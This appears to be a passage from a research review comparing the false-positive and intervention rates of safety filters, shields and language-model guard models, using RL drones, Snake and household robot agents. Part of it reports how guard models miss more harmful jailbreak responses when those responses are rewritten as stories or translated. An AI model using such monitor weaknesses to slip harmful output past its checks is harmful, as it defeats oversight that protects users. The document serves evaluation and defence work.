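The table shows those shares for test flights after training. In the "penalty" columns, the algorithm lost some reward during training whenever the filter intervened. PPO appears twice because one version chooses from a continuous range of actions and the other from a fixed list.

| Learning algorithm | Closest safe action | Closest safe action, penalty | Random safe action | Random safe action, penalty |
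|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 47% | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| PPO, discrete | 46% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| TD3 | 26% | 26% | 12% | 13% |
| DQN | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 52% | 49% | 5% | 5% |

Without a penalty, the rate ranges from 12% to 52% when the filter substitutes the closest safe action, and from 0% to 23% when it substitutes a random one. The 52% average for SAC has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, but the 46% average for discrete PPO has a standard deviation of 37, so its closeness to the 47% above it means little.

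The intervention rate in the SAC results also varied widely with the choice of substitute action. Without a penalty, the filter intervened at 5% of steps when it substituted a random safe action, 17% when it used the backup controller and 52% when it used the closest safe action. All three versions reject the same actions in the same states. As with the robot on the ledge, the closest safe action often left the drone with few safe actions, and Krasowski and colleagues observed that several unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the safe set to almost nothing. The three policies also differ because each learned under its own version of the filter, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that.

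The way corrections enter the training data had an even larger effect. One training signal treats the filter's substitute as if the policy had proposed it. With random safe substitutes, discrete PPO trained on this signal triggered the filter at 82% of steps, while the same algorithm trained with a penalty triggered it at close to 0%. PPO is designed for training data that come from its current policy, and the substituted actions do not. TD3 and SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, triggered the filter at 7% and 5% of steps with the same signal.

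Discrete PPO is also the clearest case of a filter changing the policy behind it. When it trained and flew without a filter, its violation rate in the test flights rounded to zero. When it trained with the closest-action filter and no penalty, 46% of its steps needed correction. The algorithm could evidently learn to fly safely, but it didn't need to while the filter was correcting it. Someone who saw only the 46% figure might wrongly conclude that the filter was very strict, or that the drone was in danger half the time.

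On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, most of the trained policies had intervention rates that rounded to zero, so comparing the algorithms there would have shown almost no difference. The conservative check must have rejected some safe actions, but none of these figures is a false-positive rate.

### What one filter costs eight drone policies

To separate the effect of changing the policy from the effect of training with the filter, an experimenter needs policies trained without the filter and tests of every policy with and without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) includes both. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and earned up to one point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the planned path, so the maximum *return*, or total reward, was 250.

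The filter looks 20 steps ahead. If the proposed input would leave the drone without a route to a known safe region, the filter makes the smallest change that restores one. The permitted positions cover an area 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so no policy can follow the whole path and stay within the limits. Even a perfect filter would therefore lower the return of a policy that did follow it.

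All eight policies in the table were trained with PPO. Four trained without the filter and lost a fixed amount of reward each time they broke a limit. The other four trained with it and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made, so the penalty weights in the two halves of the table are not comparable. The second group also started each training flight from a state that the filter could keep safe.

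| Training | Penalty weight | Return without filter | Return with filter | Change when the filter is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0 | 222.1 | 200.2 | −21.9 |
| Without filter | 0.01 | 229.0 | 208.3 | −20.7 |
| Without filter | 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | −11.9 |
| Without filter | 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | −7.7 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 11.2 | 212.6 | +201.4 |
| With filter | 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 | +182.9 |
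| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.0 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.3 | 202.4 | +0.1 |

Switching on the filter lowers a policy's return by 22 points, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by 201 points, depending on the policy. The results vary this much because each policy is compared with itself, and the policies' returns without the filter range from 11 to 229. The policy with a return of 11.2 had learned to fly while the filter corrected it, and it had almost no experience of the states it reached without the filter. Its 201-point gain measures how much it depends on the filter.

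An evaluator could instead subtract the best return with the filter from the best return without it, which gives 229.0 − 214.1, or 14.9 points. But the policy that earned 229.0 broke the limits to do so. Part of the difference therefore comes from the safety rules themselves, and an evaluator cannot tell from these data how much comes from over-restriction by the filter.

The first four rows come closest to isolating the effect of the policy, since none of those policies had trained with the filter. Among them, the loss varies almost threefold, from 7.7 to 21.9 points. It is smaller for the policies that faced a larger penalty for breaking limits, presumably because they stayed further from the limits and the filter had less to correct. The returns have standard deviations of roughly 10 to 17 points across training runs and starting positions, so the exact order of the losses is uncertain.

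The policies in the last four rows adapted to the filter. A policy with a low penalty on corrections relies heavily on the filter, while one with a high penalty learns to fly acceptably alone. With the filter on, these differences have surprisingly little effect on the score, and all eight policies earn between 199 and 214 points. The best policy trained with the filter beats the best one trained without it by less than 2%, which is well within the variation between runs.

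All these figures are returns, and they do not measure how often the filter intervened. At a penalty weight of 10, the average return is 210.7 with or without the filter. The filter must still have intervened at least occasionally, because the standard deviation rises from 14 to 50 points when it is off, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that every policy broke some limits without it.

### Chattering

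Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured one symptom of frequent intervention, *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly drives the system toward a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, making the control inputs oscillate. Each correction adds to the intervention rate, as does each repeat of a blocked command.

Their measure divides the change in the inputs between consecutive steps by the length of a step, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares of these values over a whole flight. With the filter on, it averaged 16.4 for the policy trained without the filter or a penalty on corrections, and 3.0 for the policy trained with the filter and the highest penalty.

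Training with the filter was not necessary for this drop, since a policy trained without it, but with the highest penalty for breaking limits, scored 3.2. In this task, a policy could learn to stop chattering against a filter it had not trained with, as long as it had learned where the limits were.

Flights with a real drone gave a similar result. Every policy flew with the filter on, and the maximum return was 375. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty earned 263.5. Training with only a penalty for breaking limits raised this to 311.7, and the best policy trained with the filter earned 316.1. The penalised policy also flew more smoothly than the best filter-trained policy, with input changes of 143.8 against 199.9. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning the limits rather than from practising with the filter.

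### A shield that hides the danger from the learner

A policy can also fail to learn the limits because a shield prevents the experiences that would teach them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a map of corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Before the snake reaches a crossing, the shield computes the lowest probability of a collision in the near future that the snake could achieve after entering each corridor. It blocks corridors where this probability is above a threshold. If every corridor is above the threshold, the shield allows only the safest one.

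An unshielded learner sometimes crashes, loses 100 points and learns to avoid the choices that led to the crash. With an ordinary shield, the learner never crashes, so it is never penalized for entering a dangerous corridor and may rate it as highly as a safe one. Könighofer and colleagues also tried an *informed* shield, which deducts 100 points for every action it blocks.

Four policies, trained with rewards that encouraged the snake to cut off its opponent, each ran for 1,000 games with a strict shield (a 1% threshold) and 1,000 without one.

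| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield without feedback, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

The same shield added 43 wins for the policy trained without a shield and 208 for the policy trained with one but given no feedback. With the shield on, the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. As with the drone, large differences between the policies did not show up in tests with the guardrail in place.

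Feedback helped, but the policies trained with informed shields still did worse without a shield than the policy that had learned from real crashes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. It applied to a choice that could lead to a collision several moves later, and a policy may learn less from that than from a penalty for the move that causes the crash.

These results cover only wins and rewards, so the number of blocks must be inferred. The strict shield prevents collisions, so a snake that crashes without it must have made at least one choice that the shield would have blocked. A policy that crashes more often without the shield therefore probably triggers it more often when shielded. If so, training a policy with a shield that gives no feedback makes the shield intervene more often later.

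The threshold also affected training. A more cautious snake, whose rewards came mainly from apples, learned slightly less well with the 1% threshold than with the 50% one. The strict shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to eat its own apples.

### Necessary and unnecessary interventions

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of shield around the same policy, whereas the experiments above varied the policy. The researchers trained one policy for each of eight control systems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and a pole balanced on a cart. For each policy, they compared a shield from an earlier method, VRL, with one from their own method, *Aegis*.

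Without a shield, 7.9% of runs broke the safety rules, and none did with either shield. Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the VRL shields intervened 473 times on average (roughly once every 10,600 steps) and the Aegis shields 313 times (once every 16,000). The counts varied widely between tasks. On one version of the cart and pole, the VRL shield intervened 1,941 times and the Aegis shield 1,133 times, while for a line of four cars the counts were 18 and 17.

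In each system, both shields guarded the same policy, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap. But the two shields did not judge the same proposals, because the runs diverge after the first intervention. Shi and colleagues point out that an intervention can prevent one violation but create the risk of a later one.

The shields were also built for the particular policy. An Aegis shield uses a simple linear formula to compute a safe command of its own, and replaces the policy's command if the two differ by more than a threshold. In the quadcopter example the threshold is 0.59. To choose it, Aegis runs the policy with different thresholds and minimises

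log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1),

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the number of all interventions. The allowed set is therefore fitted to the habits of one policy. Another policy could fly just as safely with commands further from the linear formula, and the shield would block it more often.

The two cart-and-pole systems give some idea of how much this matters. They have the same safety limits but differ in the size of the policy's network.

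| Policy | Runs with violations, unshielded | VRL interventions | Aegis interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 47 of 1,000 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Larger network | 96 of 1,000 | 826 | 690 |

Aegis intervened 42% less than VRL with the smaller network but only 16% less with the larger one. Without a shield, the larger network broke the rules twice as often as the smaller one, yet it triggered fewer interventions from both shields, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how dangerous a policy is. Each shield was rebuilt for each policy, so these differences can't be attributed to the policy alone.

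Shi and colleagues also measured the share of interventions that were *necessary*, meaning that a violation would have followed without them. On average, this share was 10.2% higher for Aegis than for VRL.

This necessity test differs from checking whether the blocked action was in the safe action set. The car in the earlier example travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose a shield brakes when the car is 30 metres from the wall. The intervention was unnecessary if the driver would have braked at 20 metres, but necessary if the driver was asleep. A perfect filter would not have intervened at 30 metres in either case, because the car still had plenty of room to stop. By that standard the shield over-restricts both drivers, while by the necessity test it over-restricts only the first.

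The share of necessary interventions depends on the policy even more directly than the false-positive rate does. If the policy would never crash, every intervention is unnecessary, however well designed the shield is, while even a crude shield scores well around a reckless policy. Aegis and VRL can be usefully compared because both shields guarded the same policies, but the share measured in one study is weak evidence about a shield around a different policy.

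A shield that rarely intervenes may still slow a policy down. Policies took 13.3 steps on average to bring their systems to a steady state without a shield, and 23.6 with an Aegis shield. The shield intervened less than once in every three runs, which seems too rare to explain so large a delay unless a few interventions were very disruptive or the settling times were measured on more difficult runs.

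### Policies that learn to work with the filter or without it

More recent work aims for policies that adapt to the filter. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy can reach the best safe performance if it trains and runs with the same perfect filter. They tested this in 2025 on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small car and two approximate filters. One filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe the current state is. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepts the action if the car reaches a safe stop.

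In one task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars. Policies trained with either filter earned almost the same return as an unfiltered policy whose training episodes ended at any violation. In the other task, the car was rewarded for driving fast around a circle inside a square of walls. The policy with the simulation-based filter learned faster and earned clearly more than both the policy with the other filter and the unfiltered one.

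Oh and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because speed on the circle brings the car close to the walls, while many routes to the goal pass nowhere near an obstacle. Comparing the two filters on the goal task alone would have found no difference, since the policies had little reason to approach the limits. The results cover returns and violations, which don't show whether the cars learned to stay clear of the filter or relied on it to correct them, and the theorem is compatible with both.

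In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues extended this approach to a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter in place. They did not penalize the policy for triggering the filter. In simulation, the policy won more often than those trained with eight other safe reinforcement learning methods, and on a real robot it learned to feint past a human defender.

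The allowed set now depends on an assumption about the opponent. An ideal filter of this kind accepts an action only if the robot stays safe whatever the opponent does next. Against an opponent that keeps its distance, it would also block moves that would have been safe. Those blocks count as over-restriction if the safety rules require protection only from the actual opponent, but not if they require protection from the worst possible one. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium policy under perfect filters cannot be exploited by opponents that also restrict themselves to safe moves, but the proof does not cover other opponents.

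Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter in training and then remove it. Their policy learns to drive a simulated racing car by imitating demonstrations, some of which may be unsafe. Each round of training first moves the policy's actions toward the demonstrated ones, then takes several steps that move them toward the actions a filter would have substituted. With a strong enough safety correction, lap times matched those of ordinary imitation, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1%. The best version of a more common method, which adds a penalty for violations to the imitation objective, had violations in about six times as many episodes.

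Learning from the filter's substitutes worked well here, although a similar signal gave PPO an intervention rate above 80% on the hovering drone. The learning method probably explains the difference. PPO used the substitutes to evaluate its own choices, while Cao and Borrelli train the network directly to reproduce them. Their proof that the actions approach the safe set covers only the situations in the training data, and its conditions did not hold in the racing task, where corrections were rare. They attribute the improvement in that task to the data the car collected during training.

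Although the final policy runs without a filter, this experiment also implies a minimum intervention rate for a filter that prevents every violation. Such a filter has to intervene at least once in each episode that would otherwise contain a violation. On this track, the same filter would therefore intervene in at least 15% of episodes with the ordinary imitator and at least 1% with the policy trained on corrections.

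## Guard models tested on responses written by different language models

Many of the drone and Snake policies had trained with the filter that later tested them. With text, an evaluator can easily avoid this by collecting responses from language models that have never run behind the guard model. The evaluator sends requests to several language models, stores the responses, has people label each one as harmful or safe, and runs one guard model on all of them. Because the responses are stored, the language models can differ only in how many of their responses are harmful and in what their harmful and safe responses look like. To find out whether the false-positive rate changes, the evaluator needs to know how many safe responses each language model gave and how many of those the guard flagged, but few studies publish these counts.

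### Nine guard models and ten response models

Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. The responses came from a set used to validate the guard models of HarmBench, a benchmark for such attacks. Liu and colleagues grouped the responses by the model that wrote them and dropped the smallest groups, which left 540 responses from ten models.

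They scored each guard by F1, which falls when the guard misses harmful responses or flags safe ones. It ranges from 0% for a guard that catches no harmful responses to 100% for one that makes no errors. The table gives F1 for four of the guards.

| Guard model | Llama 2 | Qwen | Zephyr | Range over all ten response models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 31.2–89.3% |
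| Llama-Guard | 44.4% | 66.7% | 72.7% | 44.4–74.6% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6% | 100% | 94.5% | 70.6–100% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 80.0–94.5% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a guard generalises less well if its training responses all came from one model. Nvidia trained the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral, and Meta trained Llama-Guard on responses from its own Llama models. HarmBench-Llama and WildGuard were trained on responses from several models.

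Some of the scores fit this explanation. Aegis-Guard-Defensive did best on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, which are all built on Mistral. But WildGuard also had its two highest scores on Zephyr and Starling. Llama-Guard should have done well on Llama 2, but eight of the nine guards, including Llama-Guard, had their lowest scores there. HarmBench-Llama also had an advantage, since its makers had validated it on this set.

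The ten groups range from 33 responses (Zephyr) to 69 (Llama 2), so the models can't all have answered the same list of prompts. Some of the variation may therefore come from the prompts.

### F1 falls when harmful responses are rare

F1 also depends on how many of the responses are harmful. Let p be that share, t the guard's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Then

F1 = 2pt / (p(1 + t) + (1 − p)f).

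Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, whichever model wrote them. Its F1 still depends on how many of the responses are harmful. If 400 of 1,000 are harmful, it catches 320, misses 80 and wrongly flags 30, and its F1 is 0.85. If only 50 are harmful, it catches 40, misses 10 and wrongly flags about 48, and its F1 is 0.58.

F1 changes less for a guard with few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 0.88 and 0.80. HarmBench-Llama and WildGuard may therefore have steadier scores than Aegis-Guard-Defensive simply because they wrongly flag fewer responses, without generalising any better to new response models.

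Even on a single set of responses, F1 is a poor guide to false positives. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe responses. At those thresholds, the model GLM, which had the second-highest F1 (81.3%), caught only 48.3% of harmful responses, while Iris Content Guard caught 93.2%.

### Working back from F1 to the counts

Liu and colleagues list the size of each group but not how many of its responses were harmful. For Zephyr, the F1 scores narrow that number to a small range. F1 equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of harmful responses caught and E is the number of errors. With 33 responses, a score of 94.5% is possible only if the guard caught 26 harmful responses and made 3 errors, which gives 52/55. It correctly let through the other 4, which were safe. The 3 errors could be of either kind, so between 4 and 7 responses were safe.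 Llama-Guard's score of 72.7% is possible only if it let through 5 safe responses, which narrows the range to between 5 and 7.

Aegis-Guard-Defensive's F1 here was 89.3%, its highest on any response model. By the same method, this means it caught 25 harmful responses, made 6 errors and let 2 safe responses through. It therefore wrongly flagged 3 of 5, 4 of 6 or 5 of 7 safe responses, a false-positive rate of 60% to 71%.

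The scores on Llama 2 are consistent with several different counts of harmful responses. If 6 to 9 of the 69 responses were harmful, Aegis-Guard-Defensive wrongly flagged 30% to 33% of the safe ones. Its false-positive rate would then have been about half as high on Llama 2 as on Zephyr, even though its F1 was far lower on Llama 2. If 10 or more were harmful, its false-positive rate on Llama 2 could also have been much higher.

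Five to seven safe responses are too few to estimate a rate, so the difference may be chance. A guard that caught 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 33% of safe ones from both models would have an F1 of about 34% on Llama 2, where 7 of 69 responses are harmful, and 85% on Zephyr, where 27 of 33 are. This difference would account for most of the gap between 31.2% and 89.3%. The scores show that F1 depends on the response model, but not whether the false-positive rate does.

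### False-positive rates for four response models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) publishes the counts that are missing here. The study tested how well companies' models resist jailbreaks, using an automated evaluator to decide which attacks had worked. Five people labelled 600 responses from four models to check the evaluator.

| Response model | Harmful share | Safe responses | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
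|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% (0–3.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 100 | 2 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 87 | 4 | 4.6% (1.8–11.2%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 71% | 67 | 2 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2%) |

The false-positive rates differ by less than five percentage points, and their intervals overlap. The evaluator may have had the same rate of 2 or 3% on all four models, but the samples are small enough that one model's true rate could also be several times another's. F1 differs much more between models. It is 0.86 on Grok's responses but zero on GPT-5.5's, even though the evaluator judged 98 of those 100 correctly, because none of them were harmful.

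The topic of the request seems to have mattered more than which model wrote the response. The evaluator wrongly flagged 5 of 66 safe responses about chemical weapons and none of 92 about cyberattacks.

These rates are probably somewhat too low. Timm and colleagues had people relabel a response only if the evaluator had disagreed with the first label, so any errors the evaluator and the first person shared went uncorrected. Of the 84 rechecked labels, 18 changed to match the evaluator. The evaluator also had an easier task than many guard models, since it counted a response as harmful only if the response gave specific, usable help with the attacker's request. A company might want its guardrail to block vaguer answers too.

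*Gandalf the Red* (2025) found larger differences between models under the same set of defences, but its figures don't isolate the guardrail's errors because the model does some of the blocking itself. The study tested models that had to keep a password secret and counted how often harmless prompts were blocked. At one defence level, the rate was 11.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 2.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 1.9% with GPT-4. The study attributes most of GPT-3.5-turbo's false positives to that model's weaker ability to tell harmless prompts from attacks.

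### The same response in another style or language

Response models differ in both what they say and how they write. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed only the writing style, using a language model to rewrite each of 50 safe and 50 harmful responses as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of safe responses that each guard wrongly flagged.

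| Guard model | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama | 22% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 10% | 10% | 6% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each wrongly flagged 12% of the safe original responses, but on the stories Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate was 18% and WildGuard's was 6%. HarmBench-Llama wrongly flagged more of the originals than Llama Guard 3 did, and fewer of the stories. The ranking of these guards could therefore depend on whether the response model tends to write plainly or tell stories. With only 50 safe responses, though, Llama Guard 3's rise from 12% to 18% is a net change of three responses.

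HarmBench-Llama, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged both harmful and harmless responses less often as stories than in their original form, so their lower false-positive rates on stories do not mean that they had become more accurate. HarmBench-Llama, for example, missed 12% of harmful responses in their original form and 36% as stories. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more of both kinds as stories.

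In a larger experiment, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) had guard models judge the same agent steps in translation. Translation significantly changed the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more caught fewer attacks in any language, but several blocked more harmless steps. The false-positive rate of the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 rose by 4.1 percentage points in Turkish, 4.7 in German and 5.0 in Amharic. Smaller guards' rates rose in some cases and fell in others. Nemotron 3.5 would therefore wrongly block an agent working in Amharic more often than one taking the same steps in the original language.

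Unusual forms of text may also explain the high error rate in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), whose evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The evaluator was tuned to miss few hazardous responses, which raises false positives, but the paper also notes that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, especially when they are encoded or written as stories. People disagree about such responses too. By contrast, the guard YuFeng-XGuard-8B had similar rates of false positives on two quite different kinds of text in *TRACE* (2026), where it wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe passages in which models reasoned about a request and 14.8% of their safe final responses.

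### The same response with documents added

A guard's verdict on the same response can also change when its input includes documents retrieved for the request. Many chatbots fetch such documents and give them to the language model along with the request. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects guardrails in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. They attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and collected 54,179 responses from eight language models. Five guard models then judged every response twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and the passages. The share of responses on which a guard's verdict changed, called the *flip rate*, ranged from 5% to 15% across guards and averaged 8.4%.

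The guard receives the same response both times, so these flips measure the effect of the passages, not the response model. She and her colleagues also calculated the flip rate separately for each response model. The rate varied widely, and which response models had the highest and lowest rates depended on the guard. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts least often on responses from Google's Gemma-7B, while gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model they had instructed to act as a guard, changed its verdicts most often on those responses.

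A likely reason is that some models write more responses that are hard to classify. When She and colleagues had models answer using random passages instead of relevant ones, all five guards flipped their judgments less often on the responses. They conclude that these responses were more clearly safe or unsafe.

The flip rate is a poor guide to the false-positive rate. If a guard wrongly flags 40% of one model's safe responses and 5% of another's, and the passages never change its verdicts, its flip rate is zero for both. She and colleagues had no labels for most of the responses, but they labeled 200 flips by hand, 40 for each guard. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe in 93 of these and from unsafe to safe in 107. Of the 200 changes, 127 were from a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

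These totals show that the passages created 20 more false positives than they removed, and 34 more misses. Let n be the number of flips that created a false positive. The other 127 − n flips from right to wrong created misses, which are harmful responses that the guard labeled safe. The 107 flips from unsafe to safe include these new misses, and the rest are false positives that the passages removed, so they removed 107 − (127 − n) = n − 20. These differences can't be scaled up to all the responses, because the sample includes the same number of flips from each guard although some guards flip much more often than others.

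For guards that judged only the request, the passages instead lowered the false-positive rate on 1,569 safe requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones. About two thirds of the changed verdicts corrected an error. She et al. suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content.

### Refusals in the training data

Guards probably learn some of these associations from how their makers collect examples. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers often get safe responses to harmful prompts from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. In WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". GR-Train, another training set, contains 19,750 refusals, with only 114 of them labeled "harmful".

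A guard trained on such data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on these two sets were more likely to miss harmful content when it came with such wording. This reliance on wording could also cause false positives. A model might respond to a dangerous request by explaining the danger or offering a harmless alternative, without saying that it refuses. A guard trained on few safe responses of this kind may block them more often than plain refusals. Its over-restriction would then be higher for a model that redirects users than for one that simply declines.

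A third training set, Aegis2, has 5,200 additional safe responses that include explanations, alternatives and changes of subject. Feng and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether these reduce false positives. Of the 282 harmful responses in their test set, WildGuard caught 190 and missed 92. Its F1 of 75.85% implies 121 errors in total, so the other 29 were false positives. The same calculation gives 42 false positives for each of two guards trained on GR-Train, and 60 and 34 for two guards trained on Aegis2.

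The more varied examples therefore did not lead to fewer false positives on this test. WildGuard had an advantage because its training data and the test come from the same collection. The totals also combine refusals with other safe responses. If most of the safe responses in the test were refusals, better recognition of safe explanations would have had little effect on a guard's total.

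## Experiments that change the agent behind a fixed guardrail

Stored responses cannot show what an agent does after the guardrail blocks an action. To find out, an evaluator has to run the guardrail with a live agent, then replace the agent's language model and repeat the same tasks. Unlike many of the drone policies, these models usually have not trained with the guardrail that checks them.

### Two planners in a simulated household

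*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports the clearest experiment of this kind. A language model, the planner, turns a household instruction into a list of actions using 17 skills, and a robot carries out the list in a simulated home. The researchers ran 300 safe instructions with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner and again with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model.

Llama Guard and EMBGuard are classifiers that read either the instruction or the finished plan. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules just before the robot performs it. RoboSafe also checks each action, but uses a language model for part of the reasoning. The table shows the share of safe instructions on which each guardrail intervened.

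| Guardrail | What it checks | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 2.68% | 2.68% | 0 |
| Llama Guard | Instruction and image | 1.67% | 1.67% | 0 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.36% | 3.68% | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 21.67% | 18.39% | 1.0 |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 31.10% | 26.76% | 1.2 |
| EMBGuard | Plan and image | 19.40% | 18.12% | 0.4 |
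| RoboSafe | Each action | 91.00% | 74.92% | 5.4 |

The last column treats the two runs as independent samples of 300. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/300 + p₂(1 − p₂)/300).

For Llama Guard reading the plan, this is 3.3 percentage points, about the same as the difference itself.

The first two rows are identical because Llama Guard reads the instruction before the planner writes anything. AgentSpec checks what the planner wrote, but its rate hardly changed either. It blocked 10 tasks with GPT-4o and 11 with DeepSeek. An output-side guardrail's rate can depend on the agent, but it may barely differ between two agents that produce similar outputs.

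All three plan-reading configurations intervened less often with DeepSeek. Each difference could be due to chance, and together they are weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, because the guardrails judged the same two sets of tasks. RoboSafe's difference is too large to be due to chance.

### What a paired analysis would add

Both planners received the same instructions, so an analysis could compare Llama Guard's verdicts on each instruction. Llama Guard flagged 65 plans by GPT-4o and 55 by DeepSeek. Let b be the number of instructions on which it flagged only GPT-4o's plan, and c the number on which it flagged only DeepSeek's. Then b − c is 10, with a standard error of about √(b + c) if the choice of planner makes no difference.

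If the verdicts for the two planners were unrelated, b + c would be about 96, and the difference would again be about one standard error. But Llama Guard might have flagged the same 55 instructions with both planners and 10 more with GPT-4o alone, in which case b + c would be 10 and the difference would be 3.2 standard errors. The published percentages are compatible with either extreme. The actual value of b + c is probably somewhere between, since an instruction to cook something is likely to produce a plan with knives and a stove whichever model writes it.

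A second run with the same planner would also help, because a language model can write a different plan each time it receives the same instruction, and some verdicts would change as a result. Only changes beyond that variation are evidence of a difference between the planners.

### Why RoboSafe's rate might have fallen

RoboSafe can stop a task at any step, so it stops a larger share of tasks when plans are longer. Suppose it wrongly blocks each harmless action with the same probability. If GPT-4o's plans had ten actions, a rate of 91% per task would mean a probability of about 21% per action. At that probability, RoboSafe would stop 75% of tasks whose plans had 5.7 actions. DeepSeek could therefore have produced the whole drop just by writing plans 43% shorter.

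RoboSafe's interventions reduced task completion with both planners, from 64.77% to 11.33% with GPT-4o (53 points) and from 61.87% to 20.74% with DeepSeek (41 points). Some agents recovered after a block because RoboSafe can request a revised plan. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe intervened in all but 27 tasks, yet the agent completed 34, so at least 7 of the completed tasks involved an intervention.

Another possible explanation is that the guardrail changed along with the agent. RoboSafe calls a general-purpose language model, as do two other guardrails in the study, RoboGuard and MADRA. The study does not name this model or state whether it stayed the same when the planner changed. The researchers may have used GPT-4o for both the guardrail and the planner in one run, and DeepSeek for both in the other.

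The running times suggest that something about these guardrails did change. On safe tasks with GPT-4o, the agent took 2.77 times as long with RoboGuard as without a guardrail, and 2.67 times as long with MADRA. With DeepSeek, the ratios were 15.05 and 4.70. If the only change were a faster planner, the extra time as a multiple of the baseline would have grown by the same factor for both guardrails. Instead, it grew about eightfold for RoboGuard and twofold for MADRA. Rewriting rejected plans probably explains little of this, since RoboGuard intervened on only 3.34% of safe instructions with DeepSeek. Either a different language model inside the guardrails or a slow server would explain it.

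Llama Guard and EMBGuard don't have this problem, because each is a single fine-tuned model that works independently of the planner. Their comparisons in the household experiment are therefore clean, and in them the planner made little measurable difference. The one large difference in the experiment may not be due to the planner.

### An identical ranking of twelve configurations

The researchers also ranked twelve guardrail configurations by the average of five scores. Two scores measure resistance to attacks, and the others measure false positives, task completion and speed. The ranking was identical with both planners.

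The guardrails' false-positive rates range from under 2% to over 90%, while changing the planner moved no rate in the table by more than about 16 points. When guardrails differ this much, a moderate effect of the agent rarely changes their order, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who can test with only one planner.

But a guardrail's rank on an average of five scores can stay the same while the individual scores change. With DeepSeek, RoboSafe's false-positive rate fell by 16 points and its completion rate rose by 9, which together add about 5 points to its average, but it still ranked last. A guardrail could also block many more safe tasks with one planner than with another and keep the same average by running faster or stopping more attacks.

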